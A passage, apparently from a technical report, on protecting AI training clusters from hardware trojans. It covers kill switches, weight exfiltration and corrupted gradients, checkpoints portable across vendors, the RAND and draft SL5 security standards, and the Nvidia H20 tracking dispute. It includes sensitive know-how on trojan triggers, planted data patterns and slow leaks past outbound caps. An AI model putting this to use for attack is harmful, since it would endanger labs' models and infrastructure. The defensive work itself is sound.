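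Besides writing kernels, an owner who mixes vendors has to get their hardware to communicate. Hu and colleagues spent much of their effort on this communication, where a fault may appear only when many machines run together. If one AI agent writes both vendors' kernels, it could make the same mistake in both, much as the AI-written programs tested by Ron and colleagues often failed on the same inputs. Shared mistakes would weaken the comparison between the vendors, so an owner who relies on it should have different agents or people write each vendor's kernels.

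## Keeping the cluster running if chips are switched off

Splitting accelerators evenly between two vendors would keep half the cluster training if one vendor's accelerators shut down, but many owners will buy most of theirs from a single vendor. Those owners can make a hidden kill switch harder to trigger and prepare to finish the run on other hardware if it triggers anyway.

### Why ordinary spares don't help

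Large clusters survive ordinary hardware failures with checkpoints (regular backups of the training state) and a stock of spare parts. At the rate Salpekar and colleagues expect, the example cluster would have about 80 failures a day. If each failure disables one accelerator for two days, about 160 would be down at any time, and 200 spares would almost always be enough.

Spares and checkpoints don't help if every chip shares the same kill switch. The spares are the same type, so they may stop too, leaving no working machine to load the checkpoint. The damage could also be permanent, for example if the trojan blows fuses inside the chip or erases firmware that the chip needs to start.

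Waksman and Sethumadhavan (2011), in *Silencing Hardware Backdoors*, suggest a way to stop trojans without finding them. A trojan has to detect its trigger, so they disrupt what it can detect. Regular power resets keep a counter from reaching its target, scrambled inputs hide a trigger value, and reordered or dummy inputs break up a trigger sequence. On standard processor benchmarks, the slowdown averaged less than 1 percent.

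The scrambling circuits were meant to guard against a malicious designer of one component, so they could go inside the same processor as that component. An owner who distrusts the foundry can't rely on anything inside the accelerator and has to apply these ideas from outside, where they work less well.

### Blocking signals from outside

When an owner isolates the cluster to block shutdown signals, the management network needs the most attention, because it reaches every server and carries firmware updates, clock signals and commands to turn machines off. An intruder on that network could shut down the cluster even if no chip contained a trojan.

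A filter can accept only a short list of management commands and create a new packet for each instead of forwarding the original, which leaves little room for a hidden signal. It can also limit how fast commands take effect. The example cluster would fill 1,366 racks of 72 accelerators, so if the filter lets only one rack power down per minute, turning off the whole cluster would take almost 23 hours.

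Isolating the cluster from outside networks doesn't block a shutdown signal that arrives in something the owner deliberately lets in, such as a software update or the training data. It also fails against a chip that stops when an expected signal doesn't arrive. The licence scheme described by CNAS works that way, so cutting off the network could shut down chips that use it.

### Disguising the data

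Encrypting traffic can't hide data patterns from the accelerators, but the owner can make the numbers they process hard for an attacker to predict.

A model trained from scratch starts with random weights. If the owner keeps the random seed secret, an attacker who plants a sentence on the web can't calculate the activations it will produce. The attacker may still be able to predict the input, because software converts each token to a number using a list that is often public. To prevent this, the CPUs that prepare the data can renumber the list at random. With 100,000 tokens, the chance that four different planted tokens get the numbers that trigger the trojan is about one in $10^{20}$. Renumbering adds almost no overhead, since the model can learn from any numbering.

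If the run starts from published weights, the attacker can calculate the activations as well. The owner can then shuffle the order in which the accelerator multiplies them. For a random reordering $P$,

$$AB = (AP)(P^{-1}B)$$

so the product stays the same apart from rounding. This helps because a rare trigger has to involve several numbers. A single 16-bit number has only 65,536 possible values, and a trojan waiting for one of them would probably trigger during testing.

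Neither method hides repetition. If a planted text repeats one word seven times and then another word three times, that pattern remains however the words are renumbered. Filtering out strange text removes the obvious cases, but the owner can't break up the rest by shuffling the words within a document, because that would ruin it as training data.

### Restarting chips and running some ahead of time

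A counter that resets when the power goes off is fairly easy to defeat. Suppose restarting a replica and bringing it up to date takes half an hour. Restarting all 48 in turn takes 24 hours. If the owner does this continuously, one replica is always out, the cluster loses about 2 percent of its throughput, and no such counter can run for much more than a day. If the accelerators trained for a week without a restart during acceptance tests, a counter set to trigger within about a day should have done so then. Weekly restarts would reduce throughput by only 0.3 percent but need a longer test.

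The restarts have to cut all power to the accelerator, including standby power. A separate security chip can do this if the board has the right connections. Staggering the restarts also helps if the test missed something, because the replicas' counters would run out at different times.

Restarts don't help if the trojan keeps its count in permanent memory. A separate security chip can block writes to the firmware memory on the board, but not to fuses inside the accelerator. The ageing attack that Heidary and Joardar simulated also survives restarts, because restarting a chip doesn't reverse the wear on its transistors.

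The owner can guard against these triggers by running a small group of machines ahead of the rest. Some should have their clocks set forward by, say, 60 days. If a trojan acts on a calendar date that it gets from the server, these machines will stop first, and the owner can then keep the main cluster's clock from reaching that date. The group needs its own time source and certificates because a wrong date breaks ordinary security checks.

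Setting the clock forward has no effect on a trojan that counts operating hours. To catch one early, the owner needs machines that have run for longer than the rest of the cluster, such as a rack delivered two months early and kept busy with the same kind of work. One rack of 72 chips is enough if every chip has the trojan. If only 5 percent do, the rack still has a 97 percent chance of containing at least one.

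### Finding out why the chips stopped

Some kill switches may be reversible, so the owner should diagnose the problem before giving up on the hardware. Restarting everything at once could trigger the trojan again and perhaps do permanent damage the second time. It is safer to leave most machines off and test one rack.

1. Disconnect the rack from every network, set its clock back several months, and restart it after a full power-off. If it stays dead, the chips may be damaged, or the trojan may have recorded its state in permanent memory.
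2. If it starts, replay the last batches of data from before the shutdown. If it stops again, a pattern in the data is the likely trigger.
3. If it keeps running, set the clock to the correct date. If it stops now, the trigger is probably the date.
4. If it still runs, the remaining suspects are an outside signal and a counter that the restart cleared.

A shutdown of the whole cluster is obvious, but a trojan that occasionally makes chips hang looks like a software fault. *OS Support for Detecting Trojan Circuit Attacks* (Bloom, Narahari and Simha, 2009) proposes a simple guard outside the processor for such attacks. The operating system regularly signals that it is running, and if the signals cease, the guard detects that the processor has stopped. The guard only detects the attack, so the owner still needs other hardware to keep the cluster running.

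Even if the tests identify a trigger that the owner can avoid, the owner would still be training on chips it knows are malicious, and those chips would hold the model's weights. An owner with an alternative should probably take it.

### Checkpoints that another vendor's chips can load

If each step takes five seconds, saving the training state every 100 steps limits the lost work to about eight minutes. It is harder to make sure the checkpoint can be used after chips are switched off.

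The checkpoint file should describe the model independently of the hardware. It should store each set of weights with a name, a shape and an ordinary number format such as 32-bit floating point, rather than in the slices or compact 8-bit formats used by one vendor's chips. It also has to include the optimizer state, the position in the training data, the random seeds and the secret token numbering. The only convincing test is to load a recent checkpoint on the second vendor's accelerators every week or so, train for a few hundred steps, and compare the loss with the original run's.

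Many systems keep recent checkpoints in the training servers' memory because that is fast, but those copies disappear if the servers lose power. Storage servers can also become unreachable if their network cards have the same kill switch as the cluster's cards, so at least one copy should be on storage servers that use a different make of network card. The decryption keys should also be available without any of the suspect chips.

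A checkpoint of a model with a trillion weights is 12 terabytes. Copying one every hour takes about 27 gigabits per second, which is easy inside the cluster but far above any safe cap on outbound traffic. The hourly copies should therefore go to a separate store inside the guarded perimeter, and guards can take checkpoints off site on encrypted drives less often than every hour.

### How much reserve capacity is enough

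If a fraction $s$ of the cluster's throughput survives and the run has $d$ days left at full speed, finishing takes

$$T = \frac{d}{s}$$

Suppose a second vendor supplies 10 percent of the example cluster's throughput and everything else stops with 30 days of training left. The run then needs another 300 days, though the owner may be able to buy replacements in the meantime. If full capacity returns after $D$ days, before the run has finished, the total time from the shutdown to the end of the run is $D + d - sD$ days. The last column uses an illustrative $D$ of 90 days, which may be optimistic for an order of this size.

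| Share that survives | Days to finish without replacements | Days to finish if full capacity returns after 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | Never | 120 |
| 1% (a pool for spot checks) | 3,000 | 119 |
| 10% | 300 | 111 |
| 25% | 120 | 98 |
| 50% | 60 | 60 |

If replacements arrive after 90 days, a 10 percent reserve saves only nine days of the full cluster's work. The reserve is much more useful if replacements take a year or never come, which could happen if many companies lose the same chips at once and all try to buy from the remaining vendors. For an owner who can't afford a large reserve, a contract for fast delivery from a second vendor may be worth more than a few thousand extra accelerators.

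The reserve can run experiments or serve users until the owner needs it, although the owner then has to pay to maintain two sets of software. If its accelerators are similar in speed and memory to the rest, a reserve of 10 percent of the cluster can run nearly five replicas of the model. These can keep the original batch size, and therefore the same training recipe, if each processes about ten times as much text before they average their gradients.

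The reserve also needs its own network cards, switches and CPUs, of different makes from the main cluster's.

### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

Suspicions about kill switches are hard to settle. SecurityWeek's *New Technique Detects Hardware Trojans* reports that after Israel's 2007 air strike on Syria, people speculated that the processors controlling Syrian radar had a built-in kill switch. The article adds that there were no proven examples of hardware trojans when it was written.

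The best-known dispute about AI chips began with American plans to stop smuggling. In 2025, Reuters reported that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist, wanted rules to track exported chips and stop unlicensed ones from starting up. Foster said much of the tracking technology was already built into Nvidia's chips, and independent experts agreed. On 15 May, eight lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require chipmakers to include a way to verify a chip's location (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025).

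On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, a GPU sold in China. In a statement quoted by TRT World (2025), the regulator said US AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips have mature technology for tracking and remote shutdown. It asked the company to explain the "backdoor security risks" and, according to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), to submit proof. The shutdown claim goes further than Reuters' earlier report. In that report, Foster and the experts said existing technology could track chips, but blocking chips from starting without a licence was a requirement Foster wanted in the rules.

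Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia told the Associated Press its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone control them remotely. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia argued that a built-in kill switch is a permanent flaw that hackers could exploit, and compared it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. It did not object to optional monitoring software that the customer controls.

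Nvidia's denial is evidence about what the company designed. It can't rule out a foundry-level compromise, because Nvidia wouldn't necessarily know about one.

The legislation has since moved closer to passing. In July 2026, Senate leaders planned to add the Chip Security Act and two other export bills to the annual defence bill. China's embassy objected to including "negative content about China" in the bill and warned of damage to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). A day later they were still not law, and Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, described the Chip Security Act as requiring location tracking or inventory monitoring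 for advanced AI chips shipped abroad.

The American chip industry has given mixed signals about whether tracking is practical. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review interview. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine's request for comment.

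On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which had been optional. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the software already monitors more than 100,000 GPUs and can verify their identity and location. None of the functions Martin lists can turn a GPU off.

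Fleet Intelligence estimates a chip's location partly from communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a chip whose reply arrives within a millisecond can't be more than 100 kilometres away. Real networks add delays, which make the chip seem further away than it is. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that the location is accurate to about 20 miles at best. The software has to send data out, so a neocloud that wants an isolated cluster would have to pass this data through its guarded exit.

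### Planning for a declared shutdown feature

A location check doesn't stop a chip by itself, but a licence requirement could. Foster intends to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 under which advanced GPUs would need a licence to operate, and the licence would be verified before they could connect. An owner has to prepare differently for a declared feature like this than for a covert trojan.

| | Declared licence requirement | Covert kill switch |
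|---|---|---|
| What the owner knows | When and why the chip stops | Nothing until it triggers |
| Effect of isolating the cluster | May prevent renewal and stop the chips | Blocks outside signals only |
| Useful preparation | Long licences, offline renewal, staggered expiry dates | Restarts, machines running ahead, reserve capacity |
| Who could misuse it | The issuer, or anyone who steals its keys | Whoever inserted it or learns the trigger |

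An owner who has to accept licences should ask for ones that outlast the training run and that staff can load without a network connection. If the licences for different replicas expire on different days, a failed renewal stops one replica instead of 48.

Nvidia's objection to kill switches is partly valid even when the feature is public. If the issuer can revoke licences remotely, anyone who steals the revocation key could stop every chip of a type. A foundry could also exploit the feature, because a trojan would need only a small circuit to make the chip behave as if its licence had expired. Owners of chips with a declared shutdown feature therefore still need protection against a hidden one.

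## What proposals for the highest security level require

*Securing AI Model Weights*, published by the American research organisation RAND in 2024, sets out the best-known scale for judging an AI lab's security. Its five levels are defined by the attackers each should withstand. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project with members from AI labs, government and the data-centre industry, has since drafted a standard for the highest level. Both documents include measures that would limit the harm a compromised accelerator could do, but neither gives a lab a way to operate without trusting its accelerators.

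### RAND's five levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights. They estimated which attackers could use each one, then assigned defences to levels. Each level includes everything required by the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Some of what RAND asks for in hardware and supply chains |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Modern devices with a root of trust |
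| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | A review of each supplier's security |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Reputable hardware makers with no allegations of espionage |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state groups | A source-code audit of all hardware, and a hardware limit on outbound data |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Formal verification of key components, and hardware made in-house or by an extremely reliable source |

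RAND expects systems at the first four levels to "likely" stop the attackers they are designed to stop, but says only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of its attackers. It considered SL5 unachievable in 2024 and expected labs to need help from national security agencies. The experts disagreed most about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

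RAND calls network cards and GPUs a particularly large gap in the SL4 audits. Audits that closed this gap would still not show that the foundry built the design it received, because they examine only the design and its code. Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a design meets its specification, has the same limitation. The SL5 restriction on suppliers addresses the foundry problem more directly, but even Google, which designs its own accelerators, has TSMC make them. A lab would have to decide whether TSMC counts as an extremely reliable source.

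RAND also asks for two independent security layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A layer counts as independent only if it would hold after all the others had failed completely. By that definition, an accelerator's attestation, memory isolation and link encryption can't count as three layers, because one trojan could defeat them all. A guarded exit built from other chips would count as a separate layer.

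RAND suggests limiting outbound data at SL4 to 5 percent of the weights' size per year. For a terabyte of weights, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 13 kbit/s. A thief who compressed the weights 100-fold could steal them in 73 days. For a similar limit at SL3, RAND advises assuming that the weights are effectively at least ten times smaller than they look. Assuming a tenfold reduction at SL4 would lower the cap to about 1.3 kbit/s, and the same theft would take two years.

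SL5 allows two ways to store weights. One is a tamper-proof device that can run and fine-tune the model but can't output its weights. The other, which RAND expects training to use, is a completely isolated network from which at most 50 gigabytes a month may leave, after several people have reviewed each transfer. The weights of a one-terabyte model, compressed 100-fold, would take up only a fifth of that allowance, so the protection depends heavily on whether reviewers would notice them hidden in an ordinary file.

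The RAND report covers only the theft of weights, not integrity or availability, so its benchmarks don't address how to deal with corrupted gradients or a kill switch.

### What the draft SL5 standard adds

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has a wider aim, since it lists confidentiality, integrity and availability as objectives. Version 0.1 is dated March 2026, and the SL5 Task Force (2026) updated it in June without changing the version number. No later version seems to be public.

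The assumed adversary has the equivalent of 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge. It can spend years and up to $1 billion on the attack, and it can use state infrastructure. Such an attacker could plausibly consider compromising a foundry.

The draft supplements NIST's general catalogue of security controls and covers only measures that take years to prepare. The task force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. The main structure is a weight enclave, an isolated part of the lab's network that contains every machine with direct access to the protected weights. These are the requirements that matter most for untrusted chips:

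- Accelerators encrypt everything they send to each other, and check each other's identity without relying on the CPU.
- Data stay encrypted until they are inside the accelerator, which shuts the CPU out of the relevant memory before decrypting them.
- Accelerators run only signed code, down to the individual operations that make up a job.
- Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave.
- Each enclave stays within one facility and has no direct network connection to another enclave. Larger transfers travel on encrypted drives.
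- Links between facilities, which connect the lab's wider network, pass through two encryptors from different suppliers.

Under a strict reading, the requirement to decrypt data only inside the accelerator means switches can't hold keys, which also rules out ordinary in-network reduction. But the control on links between accelerators doesn't mention switches, so a lab should state in its purchase contracts that switches must not hold keys.

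The draft also removes the CPU from the trusted computing base (the components that must behave correctly for a security claim to hold). This improves on current products such as Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, where memory isolation and code checks still depend on a protected program on the CPU. The draft cites Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design in which the accelerator controls its own memory and its firmware checks that operations run in an approved order. Without that check, a compromised CPU might combine harmless operations into one that leaks data.

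### Why the accelerator remains trusted

Removing the CPU means the accelerator itself has to store the keys, prove its identity, isolate its memory and reject unsigned code. Its identity keys are installed at the factory, and it accepts only firmware signed by its manufacturer. This protects well against an intruder who controls the server, but does little against a malicious foundry.

The draft says that someone who modifies a chip during manufacturing "can install hardware backdoors that bypass all other security mechanisms". It therefore asks chip providers to use anti-tamper technology throughout design, manufacturing and integration. The lab still depends on the provider and, in practice, on the provider's foundry.

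Labs also have to test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery. The tests check that the CPU can't read protected memory, that attestations are valid and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. A chip with a dormant trojan would pass all three. The draft adds physical inspection by methods such as X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests. These may well expose counterfeit parts or a swapped component, but they are unlikely to find a few altered cells in an accelerator.

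The table shows how far the draft would limit a compromised accelerator anyway.

| What the trojan tries to do | What limits it | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Send out the weights | Isolated network, hardware limit on outbound data, shielded racks | A slow theft, if the limit is too high |
| Send out a key or a training method | The same measures | A leak within seconds or hours |
| Corrupt the training results | No control that checks results | Most corruption |
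| Stop on a signal from outside | Isolated network | A shutdown triggered by a counter or by planted data |

The limit on outbound data is the most valuable of these measures against a bad accelerator, because it sits outside the accelerator and works whether or not anyone detects the theft. The draft gives no figure for the limit and lists the right threshold as an open question. According to the draft, the limit works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave. To keep those outputs small, a lab could remove the model's intermediate reasoning, or send out only a high-level plan for an experiment and let a weaker model outside the enclave carry it out.

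RAND's experts disagreed about such limits. Some considered them an extremely useful defence that needn't hinder legitimate work, while others called them ineffective and harmful to that work. For a cluster used only for training, the first group has the better case, because little data has to leave it.

The draft is also meant to protect research and software that would help a rival build a similar model, and a limit suited to weights doesn't fully protect these. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to RAND's earlier report, explains that such knowledge is compact and can leak through very slow channels. At 1.3 kbit/s, a megabyte of compiled training code and settings would take less than two hours to send. The paper's main remedy is to divide the knowledge among people and systems, which is hard to apply to an accelerator that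 has to run the code.

To limit radio leaks, the shielded racks have to weaken signals between 1 kHz and 10 GHz by 100 decibels, which cuts their power by a factor of ten billion.

### The missing check on results

No control in version 0.1 requires a lab to check an accelerator's arithmetic. The draft does require "execution integrity verification", but this means confirming that only authorized code runs. Like attestation, this check can't reveal wrong arithmetic.

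The omission may not be deliberate, because the draft is partial and later versions will incorporate controls from other government frameworks. But checking results on independent hardware also takes long preparation, because a lab has to order a second make of accelerator and adapt its software. Buying enough of these accelerators for spot checks would cost little compared with the buildings and shielding the draft already requires.

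One control requires all outside data to be held in a separate staging area for screening. This might help indirectly against corruption by catching a crude pattern planted in web text to trigger a trojan, but the screening is mainly meant to detect attacks on AI models, such as poisoned training data. According to the draft, the best available methods aren't good enough against sophisticated attackers.

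### Different suppliers for the encryptors only

The draft's control on heterogeneity (using different technologies for the same job) names one component, the encryptors between facilities. The control applies the NSA's rule of two and has the same weakness, because encryptors from two companies can contain chips from the same foundry.

These encryptors don't protect the most sensitive traffic either. Weight enclaves have no direct links to each other, so the connections between facilities carry research code, experiment results and whatever the enclaves let out. The accelerators, which hold the weights unencrypted, can all come from one vendor.

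Under a separate control, the lab should use diverse suppliers "where feasible", particularly for critical components. If the market doesn't offer enough choice, the lab may reduce supply chain risk in other ways. This control goes further than NIST's baselines, but a lab that buys every accelerator from Nvidia could probably still comply. The draft also mentions custom development of critical components where the supply chain risk is unacceptable, but doesn't specify whether accelerators qualify.

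The rule that each enclave stays in one facility makes it hard to train one model across sites with different vendors' accelerators, because the updates would exceed any safe limit on outbound data. The draft suggests, as a speculative alternative, carrying the gradients between sites on drives once a day during reinforcement learning, where a model learns from trial and error. A trillion two-byte values would fit on one 2-terabyte drive. But at five seconds per step, the sites would run about 17,000 steps between exchanges, while the participants in Covenant-72B exchanged updates every 30 steps. Nobody knows whether a frontier model would train well with such infrequent exchanges.

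Mixing vendors within one enclave remains possible. The draft neither requires nor prevents it.

### Proposals that trust fewer chips

Cankaya considers an arms-control setting in which two rival states have to verify each other's AI work, so neither can trust a chip on the word of the other side or a commercial vendor. Each side treats any chip fabricated or assembled outside its own country as untrusted, even after inspection. Cankaya says that proving an advanced chip contains no supply chain attack is an unsolved problem.

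The proposed system therefore separates the fast hardware that repeats AI computations from the simple devices that record, compare and release data. An auditor picks random samples of the recorded work, and several kinds of machine repeat them. The design goals are for the system to work with existing accelerators, take weeks or months to install and cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1 percent. Nobody has built the full system.

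Sampling can be enough because Cankaya assumes that a cheating state wants to stay hidden. Such a state should hold back if

$$pC > G$$

where $p$ is the chance of detection, $C$ is the cost of being caught and $G$ is the expected gain. A state that had compromised a foundry would have a lot to lose, since one confirmed trojan could lead every customer to examine or replace its chips. But a mismatch alone doesn't prove sabotage, because a software bug or an ordinary hardware fault could also cause it. If the attacker can plausibly blame a fault, $C$ is much smaller.

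For a cluster owner, this reasoning works better for sabotage than for theft. An owner who discovers corrupted training after a week can return to an earlier backup, but discovering a theft doesn't recover the weights. A state might also accept exposure in exchange for a frontier model. A lab could therefore combine the SL5 draft's limit on outbound data, which addresses theft, with Cankaya's repeated computations, which address sabotage.

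### Reasons to accept a trusted accelerator

The best argument for the draft's approach is probably that requiring a trusted foundry could delay SL5 by years. Even without that requirement, chip designers have to include security features before they send a finished design to the foundry, and the draft lists as an open question whether suitable accelerators will exist in time.

Buying half the cluster from a second vendor is expensive and adds a route for theft, so a lab that mainly fears theft can reasonably choose one vendor and focus on controlling what data leaves the cluster. Choosing one vendor still doesn't justify leaving results unchecked, because spot checks cost far less than buying from a second vendor.

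A third argument is that attackers have easier options than compromising a foundry. RAND's list includes bribery, stolen passwords and a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. A foundry trojan has to be inserted long before the target model exists, and the attacker can't easily change it afterwards. RAND doesn't rank foundry attacks against the others, but it seems reasonable for a lab at SL2 or SL3 to defend against stolen passwords before foundry trojans.

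This argument weakens as security improves. RAND warns that strength against one kind of attack doesn't compensate for a gap elsewhere, and a lab that met the rest of SL5 would have closed many of the easier routes of attack. RAND also notes that states reuse their attack tools, so the cost per target can be much lower than the development cost. For example, a single trojan in a popular accelerator could reach every lab that buys that accelerator.

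### What labs have committed to

In 2025, the labs' published security commitments were far below SL5. Nevo, who co-wrote RAND's report, says in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. OpenAI committed to no concrete security measures even for models that make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Nevo was criticizing these policies, and the companies may have changed them since.

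The limits on outbound traffic that Anthropic announced in May 2025 are closer to what the SL5 draft requires. Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to move to post-quantum cryptography, which could protect signatures and keys but doesn't address a trojan in an accelerator.

Security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic helped with the SL5 draft, including OpenAI's chief information security officer and a deputy chief information security officer from Anthropic. The draft's acknowledgments name them as individuals and state that this doesn't imply endorsement, so their involvement isn't a commitment by either company.

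In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, a leader of the SL5 Task Force estimated that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. The speaker noted that labs don't publish this information, which makes actual practice hard to judge. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, by the SL5 Task Force, expects that without a change of course, AI will be automating AI research before any lab reaches SL5.

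Nevo argues that competition discourages labs from spending more on security, because a company that invests heavily in it falls behind rivals that don't, while other people bear most of the harm from a compromised model. The essay proposes that the US government map the AI hardware supply chain, consider a list of trusted suppliers and perhaps pay for domestic production of the most critical components. It also suggests a national reserve of AI components, similar to the country's oil reserve. After a kill switch was triggered, such a reserve could shorten the wait for replacements, but only if it contained accelerators of a different make from the disabled ones.

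## Choosing and testing a combination of defences

No defence fully contains every payload, so the owner has to combine several. In the table, the word in brackets shows which components can be bad while the entry still holds. "Switches" means only the switches, "cards" means the switches and network cards, and "accelerators" means all three.

| Defence | Exfiltration | Corruption | Kill switch |
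|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption between network cards, and between accelerators inside the rack | Stops (switches) | Stops (switches) | No effect |
| Encryption before data reach the network card | Stops (cards) | Stops (cards) | No effect |
| Attestation | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Isolation, with one guarded exit and a hardware cap | Bounds for weights, no effect for keys (accelerators) | No effect | Stops outside signals only (accelerators) |
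| Spot checks on a second make of accelerator | No effect | Detects (accelerators) | No effect |
| Robust averaging | No effect | Bounds, if most replicas are good (accelerators) | No effect |
| A second vendor for half the replicas | No effect | Detects (accelerators) | Bounds (accelerators) |
| Two makes of switch and of network card | No effect | No effect | Bounds (cards) |
| Staggered restarts, and machines running ahead | No effect | No effect | Stops some counters, detects others (accelerators) |
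| A reserve from a second vendor | No effect | No effect | Bounds (accelerators) |

Attestation scores badly here because it detects altered firmware, while the table covers altered circuits. If the accelerators are compromised, only the guarded exit limits a leak. Adding accelerators from a second vendor makes a leak more likely, because that vendor's chips then also hold the weights.

### Distrusting only the switches

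The owner buys network cards that encrypt at full speed, accelerators that encrypt their links inside the rack, and scale-out switches from two makers. The accelerators add up the gradients. GB300 racks don't offer that link encryption, so this design needs Vera Rubin or an equivalent whose switches hold no keys.

Rack encryption is the main cost. At a loss of 12 percent, about the most that Asad and Grunseid measured in 16-bit training, the example cluster loses the work of

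$$0.12 \times 98{,}304 \approx 11{,}800$$

accelerators. Making up the loss would take about 13,400 more, since encryption slows the new ones too. A run that waits for communication only 20 percent of the time would lose about 3.6 percent, or the work of 3,500 accelerators. Encryption between the network cards would add less than 0.2 percent to the length of such a run's steps.

The owner can reduce the loss by splitting each layer of the model among fewer GPUs. When Asad and Grunseid served a mixture-of-experts model on four GPUs instead of eight, the encryption overhead fell from about 3 percent to 1.5 percent, and throughput fell by 6 percent. They didn't try this in training, but the same reasoning should apply there.

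Buyers should carefully measure the overhead on their own training job. One early test showed a 16 percent loss when the real loss was 2 percent, because previous work had left the GPU in a bad state. Asad and Grunseid recommend rebooting before each run. Single runs in their serving tests still varied by about two percentage points, so the median of several runs is safer.

Hostile switches can still delay traffic or stop carrying it. Two makes of switch limit the damage unless both have a trojan.

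### Distrusting the network cards as well

The accelerators or CPUs now have to encrypt data before the network cards receive it. With current confidential computing, data sent between racks passes through the CPUs and travels at about a fifth of the normal speed.

Suppose an unprotected run spends 5 percent of each step waiting for traffic between racks. At a fifth of the speed, that wait grows by 20 percent of the original step. If rack encryption adds another 13 percent, the new step takes

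$$1 + 0.13 + 0.20 = 1.33$$

times as long. The cluster loses about 25 percent of its throughput, or the work of roughly 24,500 accelerators. Adding the two losses calculated separately, 11.5 and 16.7 percent, would give 28 percent, which is too high. The real loss could be smaller if the two kinds of traffic overlap, or larger if the run depends more on the network.

Better software could remove most of the delay between racks, though the encryption would then occupy 16 cores on each of the cluster's CPUs. Confidential mode also adds at least 12 microseconds to each task the CPU hands to the GPU, so engineers should bundle small tasks. Bundling about 181 tasks into one reduced the time in a synthetic test from 2.41 to 1.04 times the unprotected time.

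The owner should also mix makes of network card across the replicas, in case one make has a kill switch. Compromised CPUs and accelerators can still leak or corrupt anything. For a model that fills 28 racks, this design is poor value on current hardware, because a guarded exit limits theft by network cards at far lower cost.

### Distrusting the accelerators as well

Encryption inside the cluster now achieves much less, because the suspect chips hold the keys. The owner can leave out rack encryption and the detour through the CPUs, which both reduce throughput, so the design that trusts the fewest chips can also lose the least throughput. The money saved can go towards securing the exit, checking results and keeping a reserve.

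The owner caps outbound traffic at 1.3 kbit/s and moves finished models on encrypted drives. A second vendor, preferably using another foundry, supplies 10,240 accelerators, enough for five replicas, with their own CPUs, network cards and switches. Rechecking 1 percent of the work occupies

$$0.01 \times 98{,}304 \approx 980$$

of them, and the rest do other work until the owner needs them. Because the checking pool is part of the reserve, the owner buys 10,240 extra accelerators and not 11,220.

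Robust averaging limits the effect of an isolated bad gradient, which spot checks would probably miss. The combination keeps encryption between network cards because it slows training so little. Weekly restarts reduce throughput by 0.3 percent. The total loss of throughput is probably below 1 percent if robust averaging overlaps with computation.

A lab needs rack encryption to meet the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. With it, the cluster would do up to 12 percent less work, and rechecking 1 percent of the work it does would take only about 865 accelerators.

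A trojan could still leak a key, or change results by less than the checker's tolerance. It could also corrupt most of the replicas in a single step. Robust averaging can't handle that, and spot checks would catch it less than half the time. If both vendors' chips have the same trojan, the checks and the reserve both fail.

### What to buy first

The guarded exit should come first because it limits the theft of weights by every kind of chip and works with accelerators already on sale. Encryption in the network cards should come second, since the owner mainly has to specify it in the purchase contract.

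The third purchase should be the 980 accelerators for spot checks. Using them also requires engineers to adapt the training software to a second vendor before an emergency. Expanding this pool into a reserve should come fourth. Rack encryption should come last because it can take up as much computation as rechecking 12 percent of the training run.

The SL5 draft warns that security features in accelerators take years to develop, and that a lab can't influence a vendor's plans afterwards. The owner should therefore ask for rack encryption and external power control from the start, even if the encryption stays off at first.

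An owner who fears sabotage more than theft should buy the spot checks first and consider using a second vendor for half the replicas. The SL5 draft similarly chooses which US government rules for secure rooms apply based on whether the lab fears only the theft of weights and keys, or also sabotage and the theft of research methods.

An owner who might be caught in an export dispute should start with the reserve. If cables between buildings cross land the owner doesn't control, encrypting their traffic is as urgent as securing the exit. The test cluster of Salpekar and colleagues, for example, covered four buildings and sent gradients between them.

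### Looking for readable data on the network

Acceptance tests can show whether the defences would work against an active trojan, although they can't find a dormant one. The testers imitate a compromised chip and use a model whose loss would not matter.

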